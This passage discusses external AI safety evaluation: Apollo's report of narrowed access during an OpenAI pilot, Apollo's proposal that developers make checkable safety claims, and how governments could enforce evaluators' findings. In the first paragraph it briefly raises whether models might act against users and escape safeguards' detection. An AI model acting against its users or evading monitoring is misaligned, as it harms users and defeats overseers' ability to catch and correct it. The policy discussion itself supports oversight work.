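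On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect them doing so. The public learned of this because Apollo had negotiated the right to describe the conditions of its work. Without that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as reassurance.

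Evaluators also depend on the company for access, resources and influence over its decisions, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if any of these is lacking. Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove and report on publicly. This would suit pledges about AI research well, because it would replace vague promises such as "we will slow down as needed" with claims that an evaluator with access to the right records could check, such as "We did not use this model for capabilities research for 14 days."

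Evaluators such as METR and Apollo work at the invitation of the companies they examine, so they could not make a company stop even if they proved it had broken its pledge. They can report their findings to the company and, within the limits of their agreements, to the public. To enforce a pledge, a government would have to give those findings legal consequences, for instance by barring a developer from further training until an evaluator confirms that its safeguards meet a set standard.
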